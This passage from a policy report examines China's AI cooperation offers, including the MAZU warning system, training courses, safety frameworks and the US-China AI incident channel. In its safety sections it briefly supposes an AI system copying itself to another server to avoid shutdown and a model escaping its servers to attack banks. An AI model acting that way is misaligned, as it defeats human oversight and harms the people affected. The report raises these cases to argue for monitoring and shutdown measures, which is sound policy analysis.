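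The Chinese agency presents MAZU as a response to "Early Warnings for All", a campaign that UN Secretary-General António Guterres launched in 2022 to have warning systems protect everyone on Earth by the end of 2027. Besides forecasting, the campaign covers knowledge of local risks, ways of getting warnings to people, and preparations such as shelters and evacuation plans, none of which better forecasts can replace. Calling MAZU a response to the campaign does not mean that the UN has tested or endorsed it.

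### Seven countries, 40 countries or 30?

Science and Technology Daily reports that seven countries have a localised version of MAZU and that more than 40 use it through the cloud. The article does not define the two terms, but the difference is probably large. Localising the system would mean connecting it to a country's own weather stations, setting danger levels for its rivers and cities, and translating the warnings. With cloud access, a forecaster only needs to log in to a remote service. This takes little effort to set up and can be useful, but it depends on an internet connection that may fail during the storm the forecaster is tracking.

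Cloud use is also easy to overstate, because a country may count as a user whether its weather service consults MAZU before every warning or one employee opened an account and never used it again. Monthly logins, or the number of warnings that relied on MAZU, would show how much each country uses it.

The same ambiguity affects Xi's pledge in July to bring MAZU into use in 30 countries. China had already passed that target by the time the white paper came out if cloud access counts, but it had 23 countries to go if only localised versions do. Xi is unlikely to have promised something that China had almost finished, so the pledge probably refers to localised use or to additional countries. Chinese officials could settle this by publishing a list.

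The Meteorological Administration seems to run MAZU, and China's aid budget may pay for part of its expansion. Zhou Yifei reported from the launch of the June 2026 white paper that Zhao Fengtao, a deputy head of China's aid agency, mentioned a new public cloud version of MAZU alongside a special "Digital South" fund. Zhao did not directly link the two. He emphasized the new version's use in farming, where a few days' warning can let people harvest early or move animals.

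### How to tell whether the warnings are good

Overall accuracy is a poor measure of a weather-warning system because dangerous weather is rare. Suppose a city floods on 10 days in a year, and a system issues warnings on 20 days and is right on 8 of them. It catches 80 percent of the floods, but 60 percent of its warnings are false alarms. Over the whole year it is right on 351 of 365 days, or 96 percent. A forecaster who never issued a warning would be right on 355 days, or 97 percent, but would miss every flood.

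Users need to know what share of floods MAZU caught, what share of its warnings were false alarms, and how many hours' notice it gave. They also need the same figures for whatever they used before. The European weather centre ECMWF already publishes global forecasts free of charge, so MAZU has to do better than a free alternative.

A forum at the World AI Conference in July was due to present the results of MAZU's first year, according to CCTV News's *“AI+”到底“+”什么？* (2026). The article, published before the forum, said MAZU had improved early warning around the world, but it gave no measurements and quoted no forecasters from countries that use the system. The weather services of the seven countries with localised versions could provide the best evidence, because they know which storms they warned about before and after they got the system.

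### What can a collection of successes show?

The October white paper's cases are of the same kind as those in the NDRC's yearly casebook, *AI from China Benefits the World*. An arm of Xinhua produced the 2026 edition, which covers projects in more than 20 countries, and one of its stated aims was "showcasing China's wisdom and solutions", according to Xinhua Silk Road's *Case collection released in Shanghai highlights AI-based global cooperation for mutual benefit* (2026). The head of the NDRC unveiled the previous edition, according to Belt and Road Portal's *AI-themed case collection unveiled, highlighting global achievements in AI cooperation* (2025).

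Brasil de Fato's *Iniciativa do MST para agricultura familiar é escolhida pela China* (2026) reports that the Brazilian project was one of the ten examples the NDRC chose in July 2026. It had therefore already been selected as good news before it appeared in the October white paper. Governments and charities everywhere publish brochures like this, and doing so isn't dishonest, but the chosen cases may not be typical.

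Selection alone can produce impressive numbers. If 100 farming projects had no effect, in places where chance typically moves average incomes up or down by 20 percent in a year, the ten with the best results would still show an average rise of about 35 percent. A report that included only those ten could give every figure correctly and still mislead readers into thinking the projects had worked.

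Selected cases show that something is possible. The Brazilian project shows that Chinese researchers, a Brazilian social movement and two governments can work together for several years, and that small Chinese machines can run on north-eastern farms. The cases also give outsiders names and places to check, so journalists can go to Apodi and count the tractors. But the cases can't show how often such projects fail, what an average one achieves or whether the money would have done more good elsewhere. The same is true of the white paper's other examples, such as the course for African university teachers and the legal AI model.

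The NDRC could easily make its collections much more informative by going back to every project in the 2024 and 2025 volumes and reporting which are still running, who pays for them now and what they have achieved. A foreign university could do the same without permission, starting from the published names. If most of the older projects were still in use after the Chinese teams had left, that would be better evidence that they worked than any of the percentages given for the newer ones.

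## What training does China offer, and to whom?

China mostly offers short AI courses to people from developing countries, and it also helps train small groups of African university lecturers. Xi Jinping has promised 5,000 training places over five years, or about eight a year for each developing country. The organisers usually report how many people attended, but rarely what they did afterwards.

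### The programme for African lecturers

The October white paper's example is a programme on AI computing for university teachers. Its partners are Peking University, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI), which China's science ministry and the Beijing city government helped to set up, and the African Union's research council (ASRIC). The programme covers teachers from 10 African countries, according to Science and Technology Daily, and the partners hope to reach 52 in the long term, nearly all of the African Union's 55 members.

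The council's vice-president, Khaled Ghedira, gave a slightly different number in July. He told a forum at the World AI Conference that teachers from 11 countries had already received training, according to *Multiple Major Achievements Released for the First Time* (2026), by the Center for Global AI Innovative Governance at Fudan University in Shanghai. He may have been including another course.

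ScienceAfrica's *call for application in artificial intelligence capacity development* invited lecturers to apply by 25 June 2026 for the second group, which had 15 places. The subjects were AI systems, computing infrastructure, curriculum development and emerging technologies. *AI Compute Faculty Development Initiative*, a notice from the Ghanaian university KNUST, describes the participants as "seed teachers" who will start practical AI courses at their own universities. Neither notice gives the length of the course, the size of the first group or the source of funding, though the council has separate guidelines for applicants.

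Such a small programme could matter because the lecturers are meant to be seed teachers, who pass on what they learn to their own students. If all 15 went home and each taught 60 students a year, 900 students a year would benefit. If only five got a new course approved, the number would fall to 300. The programme's reach therefore depends heavily on the home universities, which decide what their staff teach.

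The target of 52 countries is less ambitious than it sounds, because three groups of 15 could include one lecturer from each of the other 42 countries. One trained lecturer can start a course, but it may end if they move to a company or a university abroad.

Equipment is another obstacle, because a lecturer trained to run large models on many chips may return to a department that has none. Canada's development research agency, IDRC, is spending 8.4 million Canadian dollars over three years to widen African researchers' access to computing power, according to its *Africa Compute Initiative*. Lecturers can still teach a good deal with small models on ordinary computers, but students can't practise managing a large cluster that way.

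### What the AI for Good recognition means

Science and Technology Daily reports that the programme was an "outstanding case" of the 2026 AI for Good initiative, which belongs to the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN agency for telecommunications. Since early 2024 the ITU has collected examples of useful AI under the name Innovate for Impact. Organisations submit their own projects, and the ITU had received 219 submissions from 38 countries by September 2025, according to eTrade for all's *Innovate for Impact* (2025).

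The new edition, ITU's *AI for Good Innovate for Impact Interim Report 2026* (2026), is much larger. It lists 267 cases, including an emotional companion robot, a system for assembling freight trains and a Chinese bank's AI platform. None of the case titles mentions African lecturers. One case is FlagOS, BAAI's open-source software for running AI programs on different makers' chips. The training may be part of that entry, or the white paper may be referring to another AI for Good list.

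If the recognition does refer to this collection, it probably means that the ITU's reviewers found the submission worth including. It would not mean that anyone visited the lecturers' universities to check whether they were teaching new courses. The collection also has some Chinese state backing. The 2025 edition of ITU's *AI for Good Innovate for Impact* thanks China's industry ministry for its "generous support". That doesn't show that the ministry influenced the selection, but it makes the recognition weaker evidence than an award with no Chinese sponsor would be.

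### The 2024 action plan and its progress report

The Chinese government has a much broader programme, the AI Capacity-Building Action Plan for Good and for All. It published the plan in September 2024, a few months after the UN General Assembly adopted China's resolution on AI capacity-building. In October 2026 it released a progress report at the Global Governance Forum in Xiong'an, a new city south of Beijing. The forum drew nearly 400 people from more than 90 countries and organisations (Hu, 2026, *Global Governance Forum concludes in Xiong'an New Area*). It ended on 25 October, six days before the white paper's launch.

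The progress report covers two years of results, practical experience and individual cases, Xinhua reports. Its central argument is that access to technology is a starting point and that countries should eventually develop AI themselves. To do that, they need models, data and skilled people together, and their needs should determine what China supplies. Foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun went further at a briefing on 26 October, saying that every country "has the right to possess the foundational capabilities for independent AI development", according to Xinhua's *China welcomes more countries to explore pathways for AI capacity-building cooperation* (2026).

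A country that develops AI independently needs engineers who can adapt a model, test it and keep it running without the supplier. That is a high standard for a training programme, because a two-week course can introduce people to this work but can't replace years of practice.

Xinhua's reports of the briefing contain no figures from the progress report. The best available figures cover one part of the effort, the Group of Friends at the UN, an informal group of countries interested in AI capacity-building. China set it up in 2024 and chairs it jointly with Zambia. By May 2026 the group had held four open meetings and three workshops in China, with nearly 200 representatives of member states in all, according to China Daily's *China Calls for Stronger Intl Cooperation on AI* (2026). China's UN ambassador, Fu Cong, announced plans for regional workshops in Africa and the Asia-Pacific with the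 UN's economic and social department.

The government also runs courses for particular regions. It has expanded them since the start of 2026 for South-East Asian, Central Asian and Arab countries, according to the Belt and Road News Network.

### Inside one course

The Center for Global AI Innovative Governance's *CGAIG Supported the Successful Hosting of the International Training Program* (2026) gives the most detailed public account of a government course. The science ministry hosted the course in Shanghai from 11 to 25 April 2026, and the China Internet Network Information Center organised it. The course had 18 lecturers and 21 participants from 12 developing countries, including Pakistan, Indonesia, Ethiopia and Rwanda.

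Academics lectured on steelmaking, health care, machine vision and the use of AI in seismic exploration. Staff from ByteDance, the phone maker OPPO, the AI developer MiniMax and two other companies talked about their industries. A director at the China Electronics Standardization Institute described work on AI standards, and an associate dean of Fudan's School of Marxism discussed how recent advances in AI relate to China's governance model. The participants also visited the financial technology company Ant Group and an industrial supplier.

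The course had 18 lecturers in 15 days, so participants can't have studied any subject in depth. The center describes lectures and visits but no programming exercises, tests or projects to finish at home. It says participants became more aware of China's AI industry, governance framework and practical experience. Several saw the course as a starting point and wanted to do joint research with Chinese institutions.

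A civil servant who has to write an AI strategy could learn a lot from such a course, especially from meeting people who run large systems, but an engineer who needs to build a helpline in Swahili would get much less. The African lecturers' programme has a narrower subject and its participants are expected to produce something, so it comes closer to the government's aim of independent development.

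### How much is 5,000 places?

In July, Xi pledged 5,000 places in specialised AI training over the next five years, all for developing countries. If the places were divided equally among some 130 developing countries, each would get about 38, or about eight a year.

Thirty-eight trained officials would matter more in a small country than in a large one. In Lesotho, which has just over two million people, they could include most of those who work on digital policy. In Ethiopia, which has well over 100 million, they would hardly be noticeable outside a few ministries. China is unlikely to divide the places equally, though, and may favour countries that already have close ties with it.

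At 21 participants per course, meeting the pledge of 1,000 places a year would take about 48 courses, or nearly one a week. Larger classes or online teaching would make that easier, but Xinhua does not report whether online places count towards the pledge.

The length of the courses matters as much as the number of places. If each place lasts 15 days, like the Shanghai course, 5,000 places provide 75,000 days of training. A two-year master's degree takes about 730 days, so the whole pledge would provide roughly as much training time as 100 master's degrees. Short courses for 5,000 people make sense if the aim is for many officials to understand AI, but 100 well-trained engineers might achieve more if the aim is for countries to build their own systems.

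### The cooperation centres

The international AI application centres that Xi promised in July are for six groups of countries: ASEAN, the Arab League, the African Union, the Latin American group CELAC, the SCO and BRICS. BRICS is a group of large emerging economies that includes Brazil, Russia, India, China and South Africa. As with the China-SCO centre, some of this work began before the pledge. Two days before Xi's speech, Xinhua reported that China already had an AI development and cooperation centre for the BRICS countries, so the promised centre may be an expansion of that one.

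The two Malaysian centres opened at the same time in early June 2026, one in Kuala Lumpur and the other in an industrial park in Qinzhou, a port city in southern China. According to Xinhua, both use the same technology and have displays showing how customers could use it. They sound more like showrooms than schools. A showroom can be useful, since a Malaysian factory manager can see a Chinese inspection system working before deciding whether to buy it. But the benefit depends on what happens afterwards, and the centres had been open for only about six weeks when Xinhua wrote about them.

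China has a plan for 2025 to 2027 to raise the scientific and technical ability of ASEAN as a whole to use AI. The translation centre that China Daily mentioned is one product ASEAN countries could use directly. Xinhua presents the BRICS centre as a model of cooperation among developing countries but doesn't list anything the centre has made.

It is also unclear who works in these centres. If Malaysians run the one in Kuala Lumpur, they could learn to adapt and repair the systems on display, but if Chinese companies send their own sales staff, most of the knowledge will stay with the companies. A yearly list of each centre's staff, budget, trainees and finished projects would resolve most of this uncertainty.

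The UN-backed Global AI Capacity Development Network, which Fudan's centre helped to found, keeps a "contribution list" of what each member can provide, so that others can find what they need. Joseph Muliaro Wafula, who heads an AI centre at a Kenyan university, told the July forum that Kenya was among the first places to use the list. Members can compare several offers on it, while a Chinese centre mainly displays Chinese ones. The list does not guarantee that anyone gets help.

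### How would anyone know that training works?

The number of people trained is the easiest figure to collect but the least informative. Evaluators usually also want to know whether participants learned anything and used it at work, and whether anyone else benefited. For the African lecturers, this would mean checking a year later whether they are still at their universities, what courses they teach and how many students have passed. After three or four years, the partners could look for systems that former students have built.

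With groups of about 15, someone at the African research council could do this in a week by telephoning every lecturer. It would be harder to show that the programme caused the results, because lecturers who apply for AI training are probably keen to teach AI already. If there are more good applicants than places, the council could compare those it accepted with those it narrowly turned down, over several groups.

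So far the public evidence is mostly attendance figures and polite remarks at closing ceremonies. In its notice, ScienceAfrica calls the first group's programme a success but does not report how many of the group's lecturers started a course. The government's progress report may contain better evidence.

A similar programme with American money has at least planned for this. It helps 30 universities in Ghana, Kenya, Nigeria and South Africa teach a semester-long AI course, according to AIMS South Africa, which helps manage it. Google's charitable arm pays for the programme, and Google DeepMind wrote the teaching material, which anyone can use free. To join, a university must promise to submit monitoring and evaluation reports, according to Opportunities for Africans. Such reports can be superficial, and the managers may not publish them, but they would show whether the universities taught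 the course.

Older courses could also provide evidence. In August 2020, Huawei and UNESCO, the UN's education and science agency, held a five-day online AI course for university teachers in eastern Africa, according to India Education Diary's *A UNESCO-Huawei partnership brings an online training course on Artificial Intelligence* (2020). A survey of those teachers, who have had six years to use what they learned, could show the planners of the 5,000 places whether such a short course changes what people teach.

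### Skills or influence?

Researchers have mostly studied the political effects of earlier Chinese training programmes. In *Shaping the Future of Power* (2020), the political scientist Lina Benabdallah argues that China gains influence in Africa largely through the professional relationships that training and exchanges create. An official who has spent two weeks in Shanghai knows whom to call there, and may think first of Chinese suppliers and standards when a project comes up.

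Niva Yau's *A Global South with Chinese Characteristics* (2024), written for the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, examines the Chinese commerce ministry's descriptions of 795 courses for foreign officials in 2021 and 2022. It finds that even courses on technical subjects promoted China's way of governing. The descriptions are good evidence of what the organisers intended, but they can't show whether the participants were persuaded.

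It is hard to establish whether Chinese training changes policy in the countries that receive it. The American organisation Freedom House reported in 2018 that Vietnam passed a cybersecurity law resembling China's a year after Vietnamese officials attended Chinese training. But Vietnam's government already controlled the media tightly and may have wanted both the training and the law for its own reasons.

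The Shanghai course partly fits this research. It covered China's standards and governance model, and at least five of its lecturers worked for companies with products or services to sell. But it also covered a good deal of ordinary engineering.

Partner countries have their own reasons for taking part. Robert Lisinge, who heads technology and infrastructure work at the UN Economic Commission for Africa, told Xinhua in July that Africa does not want to be only a user of applications that others develop. Lisinge wants long-term technical support, and data centres in Africa where local researchers can train advanced models. Zambia's UN ambassador, Chola Milambo, told the Group of Friends in May that capacity-building is a partnership and should follow each country's priorities. Both spoke in settings that favoured politeness to China, but they asked for more than China had offered.

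The two views are compatible, since an engineer can want a skill, learn it in Shanghai and come home with Chinese contacts. It matters more to the partner country whether the course meets its needs. At the July forum, Seydina Moussa Ndiaye, a researcher at a Senegalese university, argued that developing countries first need to get better at negotiating with stronger partners. Officials could learn this from lessons on comparing suppliers, reading software licences and using contracts to keep control of data. None of the lectures listed for the Shanghai course covered those subjects.

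## What does it offer on AI safety and regulation?

On safety, the October white paper is known to contain a principle, a proposal to coordinate on security, and an AI model for legal research. None of these would detect or stop a dangerous AI system. Chinese regulators address the risk of dangerous systems more fully in a voluntary framework from September 2026, and China has agreed to discuss that risk with the United States.

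### What the compilers propose

The white paper calls for "ensuring that AI is secure and controllable", according to Science and Technology Daily. This repeats the second of Xi's four points from July. The paper also proposes "security governance coordination" as one of the paths for cooperation. The newspaper does not specify what that would involve, though the full text may. It could mean joint tests of new models, a shared record of accidents or a yearly conference. Joint tests would be a much bigger step than a conference, because Chinese companies would have to let foreign engineers examine their models.

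The newspaper gives only one example under security and governance, Renmin University's Foreign-Related Rule of Law Large Model 2.0. "Foreign-related rule of law" (涉外法治) is a Chinese policy term for cross-border legal work, such as disputes involving Chinese companies abroad, foreign investment, treaties and sanctions. Renmin University of China (2025) launched what it called the country's first large model for this field at an alumni conference in May 2025. The second version contains laws, court decisions and what the newspaper calls "governance practice data".

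Suppose a Chinese builder and a Kenyan power company disagree over payment for a solar plant. Their lawyers need to know which country's law governs the contract, and whether a Kenyan court would enforce an arbitration award from Beijing. A legal model can look for the relevant statutes and past decisions and draft an answer, which could save days of work in unfamiliar languages. The lawyers still have to check every reference, because language models sometimes invent cases. In 2023 a New York judge fined two lawyers who submitted court decisions that ChatGPT had made up. Science and Technology Daily gives no error rate for Renmin's model.

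Renmin University of China also uses legal AI for teaching. Its *RUC projects recognized at 2026 World Digital Education Conference* (2026) reports that the university's teaching agent for foreign-related law is one of the first 18 university agents on China's national education platform.

### Why a legal model is not a safeguard

A safeguard against a dangerous AI system has to measure or limit what the system can do, detect when it misbehaves, or let people shut it down. Renmin's legal research model does none of this. If someone used another model to help attack a power grid, a court could use Renmin's model afterwards to work out which laws the attacker had broken and who might owe compensation.

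The model could also help earlier, though indirectly. A civil servant drafting a first AI law for Laos could use it to compare how other countries make companies report accidents. The law might then make AI safer if it were passed and enforced. But only members of the Global Law Education Cooperation Alliance have access to the model, so the civil servant might have to ask a law school for help.

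The research network deals more directly with AI regulation. Renmin is working with nearly 30 law schools, including Oxford's, on what Science and Technology Daily calls "AI rule-of-law governance". Presidents and deans from more than 100 law schools had already attended the university's October 2025 forum, where participants discussed how to combine AI with the rule of law, according to Renmin University of China's *RUC holds 4th International Forum for Deans and Jurists* (2025).

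Such a network could usefully work out who is liable when a hospital in Kenya uses an adapted version of a free Chinese model and it harms a patient. The developer, the hospital and the company that adapted the model could each blame the others, and few countries have clear rules for this. But the newspaper names no publication or project from the network. Law professors also cannot commit their governments to anything, and they would need engineers to tell them what a model can do.

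### Three meanings of AI security

The Chinese word 安全 (*anquan*) means both "safety" and "security", so an English translation can suggest a narrower subject than the original. In AI policy the word covers at least three problems:

| Problem | Example | Usual remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Protecting the state and public order | A chatbot produces banned political content | Filters on training data and answers |
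| Preventing misuse and faults in products | A fraudster clones a voice, or a medical system misses a disease | Product tests, limits on access, liability rules |
| Keeping very capable systems under human control | An AI system copies itself to another server to avoid a shutdown | Tests for dangerous abilities, monitoring, a reliable way to stop it |

A rule that addresses one AI risk may not address another. In 2024 TC260, the committee that drafts China's cybersecurity standards, published test requirements for chatbots open to the public. It asked companies to draw at least 1,000 test questions at random from a larger collection and to get acceptable answers to at least 90 percent. The first group of risks on its list was political, including incitement to overthrow the state. Passing the test would not show whether the underlying model could break into a computer network or would resist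 being switched off.

The parts of the white paper reported in the press mainly concern the second problem, since courts and law schools deal with fault, misuse and compensation. Foreign-related law also relates somewhat to the first, because Chinese leaders want it to protect the country's sovereignty and interests abroad. The word "controllable" is broad enough to include the third, but nothing else in the reports concerns it.

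### What other Chinese documents require

Chinese officials addressed safety in four other places between June and September 2026. Zhou Haibing of the NDRC discussed it at the launch of the June white paper, as Zhou Yifei reported. The chair's statement (World Artificial Intelligence Conference, 2026) and an action plan on AI ethics both came out at the WAIC meeting in Shanghai on 17 July. CADE's *China releases action plan on international AI ethics governance* (2026) summarises the action plan. TC260 released the fourth and longest text, *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), in September.

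| Source | Tests | Thresholds | Incident reporting | Inspection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NDRC statement, June | None | None | None | None |
| Chair's statement, July | None | "Tiered" management, still to be explored | "Risk alert" for AI agents, with no recipient named | None |
| Ethics action plan, July | None reported | "Risk-based regulation", with no levels reported | None reported | Oversight throughout a system's life, with no inspector reported |
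| Framework 3.0, September | By companies and outside bodies | Principles for grading risks | No duty reported | Spot checks by regulators |

The NDRC's statement is the shortest. Zhou Haibing promised that China would "explore" cooperation on AI regulation, and paired this with controlling risks and strengthening prevention. He did not name the regulators or say how they would cooperate, for example by accepting each other's test results, warning each other about faulty products or inspecting a company together.

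**The chair's statement** comes from China, which hosted the meeting. More than 100 countries and organisations attended, but participants do not normally sign a chair's statement, so it does not show that they all agreed. The chair addresses human control directly in one clause, asking countries to "ensure that AI always remains under human control".

The chair also asks the world's leading AI companies to develop the technology "with prudence" and to equip large models with "necessary guardrails". The Chinese text also uses a word for "should" (应), and neither version defines "necessary guardrails". The chair expresses concern that the most advanced models threaten finance, electricity, telecommunications and transport, which is mostly a problem of misuse. The request to "leading" companies also applies largely to American ones, none of which is accountable to China.

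One point covers AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision. The chair wants them to have "clearly defined decision-making authority and behavioral boundaries", and wants their actions to be traceable. This is more concrete, because an engineer can build a log and a list of forbidden actions. The chair also calls for international crisis management and emergency response, but in a point about terrorists, extremists and organised crime, which would not clearly cover an AI system that escaped its developer's control by accident.

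**The ethics action plan** came from a group of institutions under the guidance of China's industry ministry and others. CADE, a project on civil society and digital policy, lists "ethical oversight throughout the AI lifecycle, risk-based regulation" among the plan's priorities. Risk-based regulation would place far more rules on a system that diagnoses cancer than on a spelling checker. The plan also supports research on explaining AI decisions, protecting privacy and reducing bias, and calls for extra protection for children, older people and people with disabilities. Most of this concerns faults in products. Research on explaining AI decisions could one day help people control very capable models, but CADE does not mention that aim.

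### The AI Safety Governance Framework

The framework contains the most detail on keeping AI under human control. TC260 released version 3.0 on 14 September 2026, according to Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026). The Cyberspace Administration of China guided the work, and research institutes and companies took part. The framework uses both "for the positive and good" and "secure and controllable". A detailed official safety text in the same vocabulary as the October white paper was therefore available almost seven weeks before the white paper's launch.

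In the preface, TC260 warns that AI has begun to speed up its own development through "recursive self-improvement", in which an AI system helps build a better one, which then does the same. The committee wants people to watch whether the speed and direction of this process will exceed what humans can predict and control. Its fifth principle is about "preventing loss of control".

That concern is not new. In *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, Sheehan and Singer (2025) found growing worry in version 2.0 of the framework about loss of control and the abuse of open-source models, alongside the Communist Party's constant concern with controlling information. They see the framework as a guide to what China's technical experts and policy advisers think about AI risk.

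The framework divides risks into three groups: those inherent in the technology, those that arise when people use it, and wider effects on society. It proposes technical countermeasures for each group, followed by general rules for managing AI and guidance for developers and users. Version 3.0 adds more on agents and robots. The appendix on managing agent risks takes up nine pages of the Chinese edition, compared with three for the appendix on grading risks.

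Li Yangchun of the Chinese Academy of Cyberspace Studies, which helped write the framework, explained the checks in CCTV News' *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026). A company assesses its own system, an outside body verifies the result, and regulators check again and carry out spot checks. Li wants the tests to change as the technology does and to continue throughout a system's life.

The framework is the closest any of the four sources comes to an inspection system. Wen Yuheng of China University of Political Science and Law told CCTV News in *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026) that it is not compulsory but gives regulators a standard for measuring companies. A company that ignored it would not break the law by doing so, but might still get into trouble if a regulator enforcing a binding rule used the framework to decide whether the company had been careful enough.

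It is less certain whether the framework contains real thresholds. TC260 calls its appendix "grading principles", which suggests general criteria more than fixed limits. A fixed limit might, for example, bar a company from releasing a model that can, without help, find and exploit unknown flaws in a power grid's software.

Officials admit that testing has gaps. Wang Zhiwei, who works at a technical centre that is overseen by the internet regulator and helped write the framework, told CCTV News that regular professional tests are still needed for poisoned training data, hidden backdoors in open-source components, and the strength of safety guardrails. In a January 2026 report, researchers at CAICT, the industry ministry's think tank, similarly described defences for AI as still exploratory and wrote that older management methods do not fit the technology well.

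China may also find it hard to put the framework into practice internationally. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks*, which covers an earlier version, predicted that the internet regulator would concentrate on domestic rules while the planned world AI organisation, now WAICO, became China's main channel for international work on AI safety. That has not happened so far, since WAICO's announced lines of work do not include safety.

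### Does development come first?

Critics can cite China's own documents to argue that safety comes second in Chinese policy. Even in the safety framework, TC260 calls for equal weight on development and security but makes AI innovation and development the "first priority" (第一要务). Only four of the 15 points in the chair's statement are mainly about security, while most of the others concern growth, access and trade. The only security case from the October white paper that appears in press reports is a legal research tool.

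Other governments have moved in the same direction. *Global Artificial Intelligence Governance Trends* (Yao et al., 2026) points out that Britain and the United States renamed their AI safety institutes, and that the summits in Paris in 2025 and India in 2026 concentrated on innovation and investment. Yao and colleagues work at Fudan University in Shanghai for a centre that promotes China's approach, but these examples are accurate.

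The Fudan researchers take a different view of safety, treating security risks as a "bottom-line issue" and describing unequal access to AI as "a new form of structural inequality". Xi raised both concerns in his July speech (People's Daily, 2026). He asked four questions, including how to ensure safety when algorithms take part in decisions and how everyone can benefit when the divide keeps widening. TC260 presents its framework as part of the effort to answer those four questions.

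On this view, training and equipment are safety measures, because a country without engineers or computing power can't check the systems it buys. The argument works well for ordinary faults. For example, a health ministry in Tanzania that can test a Swahili helpline will catch errors that nobody in Beijing would notice. The Fudan researchers say cooperation should provide "safety evaluation tools", among other things, and a partner country could reasonably ask for them.

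The argument is much weaker for very capable systems. Wider access doesn't make such a system easier to control, and freely available weights can make it harder, because users can train a downloaded model to ignore its safeguards and the developer can't recall the copies. Chinese regulators know this. In a longer copy of Wen's interview on the news site 华侨网 (2026), the interviewer noted that version 3.0 sets out prohibited behaviour in downloading and using open-source models. Wen's answer is a "dynamic balance", with stricter measures where the risk is higher. The October white paper promotes the sharing of open-source models, but the press reports do not explain how it would strike that balance.

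China regulates AI at home with binding rules. But its rules on generative AI generally do not cover a company that develops a model only for its own use, although a very capable model could be dangerous before anyone releases it. They also do not protect users in Tanzania or Brazil who download a model and change it. China's domestic regulation shows that its officials can write and enforce detailed rules, but partner countries would need their own.

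### Talks with other governments

China's most significant recent contacts on advanced AI have been with the United States. The two governments held talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024 and agreed later that year that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. Chow (2026) reports in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* that they agreed to start a new round of talks on AI safety at a summit in Beijing in May 2026. Former American officials told Chow that such talks would help Washington learn about China's advances and weaknesses. China could also learn about the United States, so each government has reason to attend but limit what it reveals.

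On 24 July, at a forum that China hosted in Chengdu, the members of the Asia-Pacific group APEC, which include the United States, issued a text encouraging "safety-first" (安全优先) AI development. APEC (2026) also encouraged members to support open-source models with strong safeguards in development and use. This condition on open source is clearer than "openness and win-win", though each government can decide what counts as strong.

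In September the talks became more formal:

- **24 September.** China's commerce ministry announced that the two countries had held their first AI dialogue under their trade consultations, as Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reports.
- **26 September.** After Xi's state visit to Washington, both governments announced a continuing dialogue and a channel for AI-related incidents. Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) gives its subject as "AI-related risks and benefits" and puts the next round in November.

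The United States calls its AI talks with China the "Super Intelligence" dialogue, while China refers only to AI, according to ChinaTechNews's *US, China agree on AI incident channel* (2026). "Super Intelligence" means systems more capable than people. China's broader term also allows for discussion of trade and development, which suits China because it wants access to American chips.

ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report, calls China's one-page statement on the summit "light on details". On 8 October a journalist asked the Chinese foreign ministry when the dialogue would first meet and whether senior officials would attend. Spokesperson Mao Ning told him to ask the responsible department, Wallstreetcn reported.

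The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, described the agenda more fully on 10 November. It would include how to assess advanced models before companies deploy them and how to keep them under human oversight, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models* (2026). This is the American description, and China had not publicly committed to any test.

The incident channel could be useful sooner. If a model escaped from a company's servers and began attacking banks abroad, an early warning might give the other country time to disconnect its systems. But a week after Bessent spoke, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that neither side had said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

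The threshold for sending a warning matters because a government that sends one also admits a failure. If Washington and Beijing define incidents loosely, each can decide that an embarrassing one doesn't count. After the Chernobyl disaster, governments agreed on a treaty that sets out when a country must give notice of a nuclear accident and what information it must send. No comparable text exists for the AI channel. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) argues that the two governments need a habit of talking before a crisis comes.

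In late November the meeting had apparently not yet taken place. Brookings' *What is next for the US-China AI safety dialogue?* (2026) advertised a discussion on 23 November about how the two governments were advancing the dialogue and the channel. The next day, Gilad Abiri proposed in *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), an opinion article for the Chinese news outlet Caixin, that the two countries next discuss what developers must do before releasing a system.

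An agreement on that would affect every country that uses Chinese or American models, but only China and the United States are in the talks. The reported terms of the incident channel do not require either government to warn other countries, so Kenya or Brazil might learn of a dangerous failure from the news. Britain has proposed a broader international compact on human control, but for now a partner country that wants to be warned would have to negotiate its own arrangement with China or the United States.

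## What do partner countries gain and risk, and what do other governments offer?

A ministry in a developing country can download a capable Chinese AI model for free and run it on its own machines, which American companies rarely allow with their best models. There is some risk that the supplier will change its terms, that the model's political answers will be slanted, and that attackers will exploit weak security. The alternatives are quite different. The US government helps American companies sell complete systems, the UN provides a forum and scientific advice, and Britain is proposing safety rules.

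### What a ministry could gain

Chinese models are usually cheap, though the saving depends on the comparison. On OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models, they cost up to 17 times less than similar American ones, according to an American think tank's report that the Chinese journal Beijing Cultural Review translated. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026), the US government's AI testing centre, found a smaller difference between DeepSeek V4 Pro and GPT-5.4 mini, an American model of similar price and ability. DeepSeek's model was cheaper on five of seven tests, with costs ranging from 53 percent lower to 41 percent higher. About seven months earlier, OpenAI's GPT-5 mini cost 35 percent less on average than the best DeepSeek model for the same results, according to Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025).

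Suppose the Swahili helpline for nurses in Tanzania answers 100,000 questions a month, and for each one the model processes 2,000 tokens of medical guidelines and generates 300 tokens. At the prices CAISI lists, the monthly bill would be about $450 with DeepSeek V4 Pro and $285 with GPT-5.4 mini. But both companies charge much less for text the model has already processed. If the guidelines stay the same from question to question, the bill falls to about $107 with DeepSeek and $150 with GPT-5.4 mini, making DeepSeek cheaper. In either case, the ministry would probably spend far more on the people who check the answers.

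The freedom to run and adapt a model may matter more than its low price. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, lists both as advantages that DeepSeek, Z.ai and Moonshot have over closed American competitors. In Malaysia, a company already runs DeepSeek's models on Chinese chips, and the national AI platform uses Z.ai models that a local laboratory has adapted, as Yao and colleagues describe.

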